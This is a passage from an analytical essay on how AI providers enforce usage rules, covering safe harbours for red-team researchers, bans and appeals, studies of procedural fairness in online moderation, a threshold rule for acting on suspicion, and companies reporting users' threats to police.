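Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. They describe colleagues who chose milder problems to study, told only close contacts about serious flaws, or waited for someone else to go first. These accounts come from informal discussions, so they can't show how much research the companies have prevented. But outsiders had already found problems such as safeguards that failed in less widely spoken languages, and discouraging their work could leave similar problems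 undiscovered.

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two commitments. In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows its published rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts from suspension. They suggest that trusted universities or non-profits could decide who qualifies, or that the company could offer a transparent way to restore suspended accounts.

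Outside vetting matters because violators can also claim to be researchers. If a provider exempted anyone who ticked a box, and 2% of the 100,000 violators ticked it, 2,000 violators would be protected from bans, possibly more than the number of real researchers. The provider can exempt vetted researchers from bans and still filter dangerous answers, since the researchers are there to test the filters.

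Providers have only partly met these demands. According to Klyman, none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have since paid outsiders who find ways around some of their safeguards. These programmes give participants permission in advance, but the company chooses the participants and the subject. Longpre and colleagues made the same complaint about earlier access schemes, where knowing an employee seemed to help.

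Researchers outside these programmes have to use the ordinary appeals process. On its appeals page, Anthropic offers no separate route for researchers and warns of slow replies. The security researcher whom OpenAI banned for reverse engineering got his account back after 11 days, a long time for someone whose work depends on it.

### Fair treatment as a reason to comply

*Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the psychologist Tom Tyler, explains obedience by legitimacy rather than fear. In interviews with more than 1,500 people in Chicago, those who considered the police and courts legitimate reported breaking fewer laws. Whether people considered them legitimate depended largely on whether they thought the procedures were fair. People wanted a chance to explain themselves, a neutral decision and respectful treatment, even when the outcome went against them.

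If this holds online, a wrongful or unexplained ban harms more than the banned user, because it weakens a reason to comply that requires no monitoring by the provider. In *Social Media Governance* (2021), Tyler, Matthew Katsaros and colleagues found that Facebook users who thought the company had treated them fairly when it removed a post broke the rules less often afterwards. The link may not be causal, since people inclined to follow rules may also judge the enforcers more kindly.

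*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts. Users who were told why a post was removed were less likely to have later posts removed, and explanations from software worked about as well as those from human moderators. That is encouraging for AI providers, which could never write to every user by hand. But the moderators chose when to explain, and may have favoured users who seemed willing to learn.

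In a randomised experiment in a large science forum on Reddit, J. Nathan Matias displayed the rules at the top of some discussions and not others (*Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation*, 2019). Displaying them raised newcomers' compliance by more than eight percentage points and their participation by 70% on average. Visible rules evidently don't have to scare legitimate users away. The gain in participation may not carry over to chatbots, however, because a forum's rules protect newcomers from other participants, and a chatbot user has none to fear.

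None of these studies shows that fair treatment changes the behaviour of professional scammers. The studies do suggest that a notice to someone who broke a rule by mistake or on a whim should give a reason that person can use. The notice could say that a request on 3 May for messages posing as a bank broke the rule against fraud, that another such request will lead to a week's suspension, and that a person will read any reply. A user who requested the messages for a staff training course would then know what to explain.

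An evader who receives such a notice learns which request the provider detected, but not the pattern that triggered the detector. The provider can reasonably withhold the details while it investigates a suspected criminal network, but the benefit of an explanation probably outweighs the risk when someone with one ordinary account commits a first offence.

Someone other than the person who imposed a penalty should decide the appeal, and the provider should set a deadline for its answer. Anthropic invites users to contest warnings as well as bans, which matters because an uncorrected warning could count against someone later. On its appeals page, Anthropic does not commit to a deadline or to explaining its decision.

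### Which mistakes can be undone

A provider can reply that it can restore an account but can't bring back a murder victim, so it should act quickly and correct its mistakes later. Whether that is a good reason depends on how likely the suspicion is to be right. Let p be the chance that the suspicion is correct, H the harm that acting would prevent, and C the cost to an innocent person. Acting does more good than harm when pH > (1 − p)C, or

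p > C ÷ (C + H).

The table applies this to invented figures.

| Action | Harm prevented if the suspicion is right | Cost to an innocent user | How likely the suspicion must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a suspected spammer | $20 | $200 | 91% |
| Warn a suspected spammer | $8 | $5 | 38% |
| Ban a suspected romance scammer | $2,000 | $200 | 9% |
| Pause a suspected romance scammer's account until review | $300 | $10 | 3% |

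In the example at the start of this section, a flag was right 15% of the time before review and 81% afterwards. Even 81% is too low to ban a suspected spammer, so the provider should review the account first and then send a warning. With the suspected romance scammer, 15% would be enough to act at once, but the provider can pause the account, review it the same day and ban only if the reviewer agrees. This protects the victims and spares most innocent users a ban.

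The reply holds for violations that could cause grave, irreversible harm before a reviewer has looked at them. Examples are a planned attack, serious help with a biological weapon, the sexual exploitation of a child, and a scam whose victim is about to send money. The reply fails for academic dishonesty, erotic chats and ordinary spam, where a day's delay does little harm. Even in the gravest cases, it mostly supports fast action rather than permanent action. If the danger is in the model's answer, the provider can withhold the answer and decide about the account later.

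The reply also depends on wrongly banned people getting their accounts back, but fewer than 4% of the users Anthropic bans file an appeal. If 10% of the 20,000 innocent people in the example appealed and every appeal succeeded, 18,000 would remain banned. To reverse mistakes on this scale, the provider would have to recheck bans without waiting for appeals.

Reports to the police differ from other enforcement because no appeal can undo a visit from armed officers. In September 2026, a woman in Florida told Claude in writing that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic contacted the authorities, and police arrested her on a charge of making written threats. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) discusses this case alongside the Tumbler Ridge shooting, where OpenAI had banned the attacker's account without telling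 the police. Reporting users more readily may help identify a killer, but it may also expose someone who only confided a violent thought.

The paper compares company policies with American rules on when therapists, doctors and communications providers may break confidentiality. Under its standard, a referral always requires a risk of serious harm and a judgement based on facts. It also requires an identifiable target, unless the company has published a narrow exception in advance. OpenAI no longer expects users to spell out a target, so it would need to publish when it will report someone without an identifiable one.

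Cheon and colleagues also want a person to review each case before the company reports it, and they want a separate justification for using the conversation to punish someone after the danger has passed. They examined 27 public documents from six American companies and found that none gave the specific factual thresholds for a referral. Since they studied documents rather than users, they can't say whether the prospect of a referral stops troubled people from seeking help.

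None of the six companies said whether it tells users afterwards that it has reported them. Telling a user during an investigation could endanger others or lead the user to destroy evidence. Once that risk has passed, a user reported by mistake needs to know about the report to correct the record.
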